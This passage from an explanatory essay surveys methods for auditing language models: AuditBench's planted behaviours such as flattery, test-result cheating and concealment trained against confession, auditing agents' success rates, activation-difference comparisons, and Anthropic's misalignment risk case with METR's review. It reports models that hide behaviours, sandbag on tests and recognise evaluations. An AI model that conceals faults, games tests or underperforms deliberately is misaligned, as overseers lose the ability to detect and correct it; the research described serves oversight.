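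*AuditBench* reuses two techniques from that experiment. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other makes it continue plain text without the usual chat format. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it in these other roles. Both techniques use the whole model, so neither isolates a capability. There was also no obvious capability to isolate, since a model could exploit its reward in many kinds of task.

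Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing tools. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They trained in each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

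An AI agent, run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and finished with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain-text continuation of many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and many generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
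| Chat and steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internal activity. Tools that read or changed this activity helped on models that had been trained on documents and had undergone the weaker of the two methods for discouraging confession. On those models, they raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had undergone the stronger method, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering models towards honesty was harmful because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

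Internal evidence sometimes helped the agent. One model criticised AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it noticed signs of AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in eight attempts. But it succeeded in 15 with a tool that generated openings for the model's replies.

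The programming cheat comes closest to an audit of one capability. The autoencoder produced directly relevant features, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not form the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps between evidence and hypothesis to narrow as agents improve.

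None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The autoencoder and two other tools took readings from 50 general prompts, which may never have activated the relevant mechanism. Making the model write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, a trigger the auditor wouldn't have thought to try.

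These success rates are a rough guide to d in the formula for a clean result. With a 10% prior and the whole network open to inspection, a clean result from a method that finds 58% of flaws would leave a 4.5% probability of a flaw. At 22.2%, the average success rate on the hardest group of models, the probability would be 8.0%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. The benchmark includes no sound models, so it can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag one.

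### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor with the earlier version of a model can look for changes instead of searching the whole network. One way is to run both versions on the same text and subtract their activity:

difference(x) = activity after fine-tuning(x) − activity before(x)

Unlike a task vector, this difference measures a change in what the network computes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied such differences in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in this study, an AI agent using the differences inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

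This is good evidence that an auditor can learn something useful from a model's internals without first finding a task-specific subnetwork, because the comparison shows where to look. But an auditor who knows the subject of the training data may still not know what the model learned from it. Training on insecure code led to broad misalignment, while training on secure code, which has the same subject, did not.

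Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect this way, because researchers create them by briefly training a model on one narrow subject, which changes a small and readable set of representations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models have this weakness, and that problems which develop gradually during varied training could be more diffuse. Their results give this concern some support, since the internal tools helped most on models trained on documents, and simple methods were already known to recover the training data of some such models.

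Like a task vector, the comparison can also miss a flaw that was already in the earlier version.

### What a judgement about a whole model rests on

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use before anyone can divide it into parts and inspect each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company makes this judgement. Its case about misalignment has eight main claims, none of which is about a single part of the network. Two of the claims are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

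Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find than it expects.

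Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

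The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The internal version included material Anthropic withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

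Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Inspecting a model's internals could help with this problem, since a positive finding can reveal a fault that the scores hide. Inspection can't yet replace the argument from limited capabilities that persuaded METR, and that argument weakens as models become more capable.
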